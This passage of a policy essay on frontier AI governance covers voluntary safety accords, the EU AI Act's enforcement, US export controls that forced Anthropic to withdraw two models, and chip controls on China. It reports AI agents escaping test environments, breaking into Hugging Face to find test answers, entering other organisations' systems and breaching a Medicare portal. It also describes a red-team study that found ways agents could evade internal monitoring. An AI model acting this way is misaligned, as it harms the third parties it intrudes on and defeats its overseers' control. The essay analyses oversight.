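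Oddly, however, auditors arrive a month before companies must have minimum standards to audit against, and the Accord sets no deadline for them to finish. Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The four layers don't require the company to show them to the government or the public, so it could keep unfavorable findings private.

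The Paris call is broader. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build ways of shutting down models within their control and to disclose known risks. Governments promise to protect whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. On paper, this is the strongest commitment in either agreement, because someone other than the company sets the standard.

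But the sentence depends on such an authority existing. European Union law already provides one for Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States, whose government did not sign and had just endorsed self-policing. Softer wording elsewhere weakens the call further. Developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy without changing anything. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

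Nobody is in charge of checking the Paris promises. The call mentions an existing network of national AI institutes, which could make test results easier to compare, but the call doesn't give the network power to inspect. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the call has no shared risk limits and reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, made the same complaint in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. He doesn't object to the contents, but he thinks they will never work without regulators to follow up.

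Even the list of members is a little uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. A day later, Government.nl listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification. This addition changes little for now because no later clause sets up any verification.

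The absences matter more than these discrepancies. The United States and China did not sign in Paris, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit points out, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. Microsoft signed in Paris but is not among the six companies in the Accord, and neither is Amazon. No Chinese developer signed either agreement, whereas Zhipu had signed in Seoul. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented the call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. The Seoul commitments, which reached further, arguably did so first.

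### Pauses and resident evaluators

The best evidence that companies restrain themselves is what OpenAI did in the summer and autumn of 2026. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Then, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A governance body would want to produce pauses like these. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on some of its most valuable projects during a close race, though no published rule forced it to.

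The second pause seems to have left lasting changes. According to OpenAI's November account, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So when OpenAI promised in Paris to build shutdown mechanisms, it was already building them or about to. The Accord can't explain the second pause either, since OpenAI had stopped training nine days before the signing.

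Still, OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again. Both pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong. A harder test of voluntary restraint would be to stop before an accident, on evidence that a model might be dangerous, as the Seoul signatories committed to do.

The other good evidence comes from outside evaluators working inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

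METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can only report what it finds and rely on customers, investors or governments to act. No American law yet obliges either company to keep the evaluators, so either could presumably end the arrangement if the reports became too uncomfortable, with some damage to its reputation.

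Outside access has probably already changed one developer's practice. Two researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Because the evaluators found a specific gap and the company closed it, this case is better evidence of outside influence than a signed declaration, although the July escape might have led to the same change without METR.

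Incident reporting has gone less well. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, which few companies in any industry would do willingly. Yet one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* in Information Age. Three months is a long delay if reports are meant to let others protect themselves. The Paris call asks for timely sharing but doesn't define "timely".

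### Reputation, liability or fear of regulation

Reputation is the most obvious explanation for why the companies took these actions without being legally required to. A company worried about its reputation should act where outsiders can see it and neglect what they can't see. The 2023 scores fit this, since the companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which is almost invisible from outside. But the scores are equally consistent with companies securing their weights without disclosing it. The resident evaluators are better evidence that reputation matters, because a company whose own safety claims no longer convince people needs someone more credible to support them.

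The threat of liability has grown quickly. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, and accused it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, has subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force this way, because a court might treat it as deception if a company tells customers that it tests its models and doesn't. Lawyers will probably respond by making future promises vaguer, much as Raustiala argues that governments weaken commitments once they become binding.

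The suits are a poor explanation of the pauses, though. The attorneys general mostly complain about harm to users, especially children, not about models that escape during training. Eight of the nine suits also came after both pauses had ended.

Liability can even discourage joint restraint. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company can avoid this legal risk by pausing alone, but without an agreement to pause together, it may lose ground to its rivals. This is a serious problem for any voluntary scheme that relies on mutual restraint, and only a government can remove it.

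At least for the pledges, the timing supports fear of regulation more than it supports other motives. OpenAI published its proposal for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that this was a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week as Sam Altman's meetings with congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* includes the voluntary White House commitments among the building blocks that a federal system could use. Later that month the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so companies had good reason to take government intervention seriously.

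The Accord's contents support the same conclusion. Illinois had already passed a law requiring safety audits, California was creating a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. The Accord's outside auditor looks like a voluntary version of what legislators were preparing. A week before the signing, 20 countries had asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI that same day, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). A promise of self-policing suited both Trump, who opposed such rules, and the companies that might otherwise have faced them.

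However, some of the companies are asking for regulation, which is hard to explain if they make voluntary commitments only to avoid it. OpenAI proposed a federal framework, and Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement asking for tools to pace frontier AI development. A careful company may want its rivals under the same rules, so that being careful no longer puts it at a disadvantage. It may also prefer to help write the law rather than have one imposed on it. A company could have both motives, and outsiders can't observe how much each one matters.

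For the pauses, fright seems a simpler and more convincing explanation. Altman's account of the July breach points to it, and the second pause also followed an accident. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back even without a regulator when the danger to their own profits is high enough. An accident also raises the risk of lawsuits, bad publicity and new laws, so the explanations are hard to separate. But if fright was the main cause, we should expect pauses to come late, to last only as long as the company's alarm, and to be less common at companies that haven't yet had an accident or haven't noticed one.

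The Accord's first deadline, 31 December, will be a modest test of whether a voluntary agreement can change what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators on site, so hiring an auditor will require little of them. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will be more informative because they have announced no comparable arrangement. If they hire auditors with real access by the deadline and act on the findings, the Accord will have changed the behaviour of companies that weren't already doing this. The only consequence in the Accord for failing to do so is embarrassment.

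If fear of regulation drives the pledges, it motivates companies only while regulation seems likely. The companies that signed in 2023 promised to keep their commitments until rules on the same subjects came into force. Where legislators never pass such rules, a company can weaken its promise with few consequences, as the history of the safety frameworks suggests.

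## The European Union's AI Act: binding duties and fines

Among existing organisations, the European Union comes closest to a body above the state that can punish frontier developers. An ordinary intergovernmental body makes rules for governments, which must then pass their own laws to bind companies. An EU regulation binds companies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them without any national government's approval, and the EU's own court makes the final decision on any challenge to the fine. The member states gave the EU powers like these over decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The EU is therefore good evidence of how penalties affect AI companies, but not of whether the United States and China would ever create a body that could impose them.

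The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based.

### Which models the Act covers

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU. The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the article copied in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion calculations a second would reach that total in about 29 days.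 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, which matters because developers keep getting more capability from less training.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before release. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. Much of this repeats what companies promised the White House in 2023, but the Act adds penalties for failing to do it.

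The Act applies in stages, and an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed some of the dates (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
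| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The amendment moved only the last two dates. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as generally unchanged. The amendment also gave the Commission more to supervise. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is one such system.

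### From a letter to a recall

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, and its powers are meant to escalate. It can first request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the Act allows it to bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* then allows it to request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

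Before using that last power, the Office can open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The developer still chooses what to promise, but it can no longer quietly drop the promise when a rival gets ahead. Neither the White House Accord nor the Paris call has a way to make promises binding.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies this maximum to every kind of breach, including giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Christoph (2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for those two breaches in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but this doesn't match the current text. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's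 parent company.

The maximum fine, 3 per cent of a year's sales, is what a company takes in over about eleven days. A developer that believed a few months' lead would decide the race might well pay it. Losing the EU market is a much bigger threat. If the EU provides a fifth of a developer's sales, a one-year ban would cost it 20 per cent of its annual sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. But the EU's power over a foreign company is still limited, because a company that finds the rules too expensive can leave the EU and keep the other four-fifths of its sales.

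### A voluntary code attached to a binding law

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should assess or reduce a systemic risk. A group of independent experts supplied that detail in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced ones. Signing is optional. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must still comply and prove it some other way.

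The safety chapter asks each signatory for a safety framework and for a report to the AI Office on each model before release. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter also defines "undue delay" by setting deadlines for first reports of incidents: two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Paris call, by comparison, asks only for timely sharing. Companies still propose their own risk thresholds, as they did after Seoul, but a regulator can now tell them that a threshold is too lax.

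The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

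Meta, which refused to sign the Code, still has to obey the Act but loses the legal certainty that signatories get. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can also expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account, which could mean a smaller fine. These incentives to sign are fairly mild, and they depend on the AI Office having enough staff to scrutinize non-signatories more closely. But purely voluntary agreements lack incentives of this kind, and nearly all the leading Western developers signed the Code.

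### What companies changed

From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, so the year is a rough test of what a legal duty does without a penalty. By the end, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The Office then sent them formal requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may not have had to publish yet, since older models have until August 2027. Still, the duty alone seems to have had little effect on many companies. If they publish now, that will be fairly clear evidence that enforcement changed their behaviour, although a training summary does little for safety and most of these companies are probably not at the frontier.

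Frontier developers were more cooperative, but it's harder to say what the Act added. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that the AI Office held technical talks to improve how they handle systemic risks. The talks were private, so outsiders can't tell which tests or safeguards developers added because of them.

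Most of the leading developers published their safety frameworks at least half a year before the Act's duties began, so the Act mostly did not cause them, though some developers may have written theirs with it in mind. The strongest evidence for its influence is xAI, which announced on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties took effect, that it would sign the safety chapter, and published its overdue final framework in August. Since xAI had already promised that framework in Seoul, the Act may only have prompted it to finish.

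The Act may also have encouraged outside evaluation. The AI Office's first requests to the most advanced developers, in late August 2026, included questions about how they use external evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their resident evaluators within the next three months. But both companies had also just had embarrassing accidents and signed the White House Accord, and with only two companies, nobody can separate the effects of those events from the effect of the AI Office's requests.

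Developers have delayed or withheld products in Europe, mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta kept a model that handles images and text out of the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, when the main dispute was over training on Europeans' personal data. Both cases predate the Act's duties on general-purpose models. They also show a weakness in using market access as leverage. A company can comply with European law by withholding a model from Europeans, but a model capable of causing a catastrophe could still cause one from elsewhere.

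The evidence that EU fines can change what a large American company does comes from outside AI safety. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under its digital competition rules. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that by mid-September Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. Going by Christoph's figure for Alphabet, the fine was less than 0.3 per cent of turnover. This small penalty was apparently enough, perhaps because complying meant giving up some advertising revenue rather than a place in a race that Google believed would decide everything.

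### The first enforcement case

On 9 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when an agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions to the test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That review was a real safety measure, but OpenAI's accident, not the Act, seems to have prompted it, since the Commission had no enforcement powers until August.

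Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November it sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This limits any reporting duty, because the threat of a fine can't make a company report incidents it doesn't know about.

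Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after enforcement began, it had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model or announced a breach.

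It's also unclear whether the Act covers these accidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions, and several lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest a wider theory, that an escape is evidence the developer failed to assess risks properly during its internal research.

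Whether and when the Act applies to testing depends on which reading the judges accept. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents all happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage at which the most worrying accidents of 2026 took place. On the official's reading, the rules apply to a developer with poor containment only once the containment fails. The wider theory would give the Commission a say in how laboratories in California run their experiments, and the companies would have strong reason to fight it in court.

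### Delay, pressure and a small staff

Critics of the Act argue that technical standards come too slowly and that industry can win delays by lobbying. The history of the high-risk rules supports them. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Virkkunen still opposed any delay that September, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay because the standards companies needed weren't ready.

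The companies had also asked for a pause of the rules on general-purpose models, but legislators didn't grant it. The Code probably helped, because it gave developers something to follow while the formal standards were missing. Experts drafted it in less than a year. An international AI body could likewise combine a general binding duty with a code that experts can revise as models change. The drawback is that companies help write the rules they will have to follow.

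American pressure may be harder to resist. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal probes to raise tensions further. The Act gives the Commission good tools for raising p, the chance of detecting a breach, but the threat of American retaliation lowers q, the chance that the Commission punishes one. The decision on whether to open the two cases this winter is probably the best available evidence of how low q is.

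The AI Office has few safety staff to check the work of several of the world's richest technology companies. In spring 2026 it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people on general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Office can draw on outside experts, and it has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which can help it learn, with few resources, what companies leave out of their reports. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

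### Models that never reach Europe

The Act has power over foreign developers because they want to sell in Europe. A company that has to meet strict rules in a large market may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the resulting spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. Some of the Act's duties should spread this way. A developer trains a frontier model once, so a dangerous-capability test or stronger security for the weights protects people outside the EU as much as people inside it. Developers can vary their release decisions by country much more easily, as Meta's withheld model showed.

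The American signatures on the Code are consistent with this effect but don't prove it, because most of those companies already did much of what is in the safety chapter. It would be better evidence if a developer with no safety framework adopted one worldwide to sell in Europe. Chinese developers would be the obvious candidates. None has signed the Code, although they could still comply by other means.

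The effect is weakest for a model that a company never sells. A developer could use its best system only internally, to speed up its own research, and release only weaker ones. The EU would then have no sale of that system to block. Any duties would depend on how far judges extend the Act to models that are not on the market, which is another reason the dispute over testing matters.

Law in the developers' home states can cover some of this ground, though with much smaller penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later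 ones. Illinois has a similar law taking effect at the same time, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first among the states. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But California also requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the EU may not be able to reach.

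## US export controls: coercion by a single state

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. No other authority has used such strong compulsion against a frontier developer. The department relied on export control law, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. The United States has used the same law since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Neither measure depended on an agreement with its target, so the two are a good test of what coercion can achieve by itself.

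### The letter of 12 June

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Officials have fairly often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter covered far more people, because Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a separate regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries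 such as China and Russia.

American users could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it had to cut off everyone to comply.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both versions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic) had broken the safeguards, and that Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other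 public models could find them too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

The legal basis was shaky. Export law fits a company that sends a model's weights abroad, but Fable 5's users receive only its answers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The export regulations also don't treat giving a foreigner in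 the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This weakens an argument the department might have made, that access amounts to an export because a rival can train its own model on the answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### How access came back

Two weeks after the letter, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, so most users had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity (Hindustan Times'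 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes his letter). These commitments are about as general as the promises of 2023. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI accepted the delay without a public order, but it had just seen Anthropic receive one.

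An executive order in early June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in practice. That seems fair, because it is hard for a developer to refuse a request from an agency that has just shut down a competitor's best product.

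### A penalty without a rule

These two cases are the clearest evidence so far that an authority can change a frontier AI outcome. It is hard to know what companies would have done without the White House commitments or the EU's Code of Practice, but here the companies made their preferences public. Anthropic objected to withdrawing its models, and Sam Altman described GPT-5.6's limited launch as bad news. The effect was also very fast compared with the EU's enforcement so far.

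The procedure was much worse than the Commission's. Kessler said that no other agency had to review the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. No published standard specifies how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected retaliation. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted that power to depend on outside assessments and to include protection against political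 favouritism.

Unclear rules are unfair to companies and weaken their incentive to be safe. The compliance condition in the first section assumed that authorities punish only those who break a rule. If careful developers may be punished too, only the difference in risk gives them a reason to take care. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer 300 and the government shuts down careless developers half the time. If it never shut down careful ones, being careful would lower the expected loss by 0.5 × 300 = 150. If it shuts down careful ones 40 per cent of the time, being careful lowers the expected loss by only (0.5 − 0.4) × 300 = 30, and a company might reasonably spend its safety money on lobbying instead.

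Arbitrary penalties could also make developers less open. Anthropic let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its launch. A company that expects a shutdown over a single jailbreak has a reason to invite fewer testers next time. A delay can still do some good even when the procedure is bad, because releasing a model first to the people who defend power grids and banks gives them time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Nobody seems to have published evidence of how many flaws they fixed during the weeks of delay.

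The order worked because Anthropic keeps its models' weights on servers it controls. An order to a developer cannot disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework does not cover open models, including leading Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The strictest treatment therefore falls on developers that the US government can easily compel, regardless of the relative danger of their models.

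### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States can't expect China's developers to obey its orders, so it has tried to limit what they can build. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. Some of the most important equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan, which introduced their own restrictions in 2023. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the densest chips. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML ships none of these machines to China, although some older types still go there.

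An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of fast memory that supply it with data. China's leading chip foundry, SMIC, lacks the best machines, so it has to print dense layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26 per cent of the chips made with SMIC's most comparable process are usable, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

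Fast memory is an even tighter limit for now. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use fast memory made in China. Half will have to use slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Together, Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output for the year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

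Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre by this measure, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat the site can release, infers its electricity use from that, and combines the result with data on Huawei's chip sales.

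Differences in power explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 170 megawatts for Horinger's computers and about 946 for Colossus 2's. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power and gets about 40 per cent as much computing from each megawatt, which gives it roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity (0.18 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07). China has plenty of electricity, so better chips would make a big difference.

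The controls probably don't explain the whole gap in compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports projections that the largest US cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts, so American companies would have more chips even under free trade. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if the controls had no effect.

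### Four ways round

Smuggling is the simplest way to get restricted chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of the country's AI compute at the time. Epoch AI based one estimate on indictments and press investigations of diverted chips, and another on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect only a quarter of all smuggling, so any single shipment will probably go unnoticed.

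Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, mostly legally, because controls on shipping chips do little about who uses them after they arrive in a country such as Malaysia. Renting will give these companies the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

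Distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs. The developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of doing this, and the White House made the same accusation in April, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Institute for Progress estimated that the American advantage in training compute, about 16 to 1, should put Chinese models 13 months behind. They are about 6.5 months behind, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. That attribution is debatable. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. Fudan University researchers object to the accusation itself, and their *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown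 and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies now call theft.

The slowest method is to replace the American chips. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is progress, though running a finished model is easier than training one. The Chinese developer Z.ai has switched on a one-gigawatt data centre built entirely around Chinese chips, but Tom's Hardware points out that China can build such centres much faster than it can make the chips to fill them.

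### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

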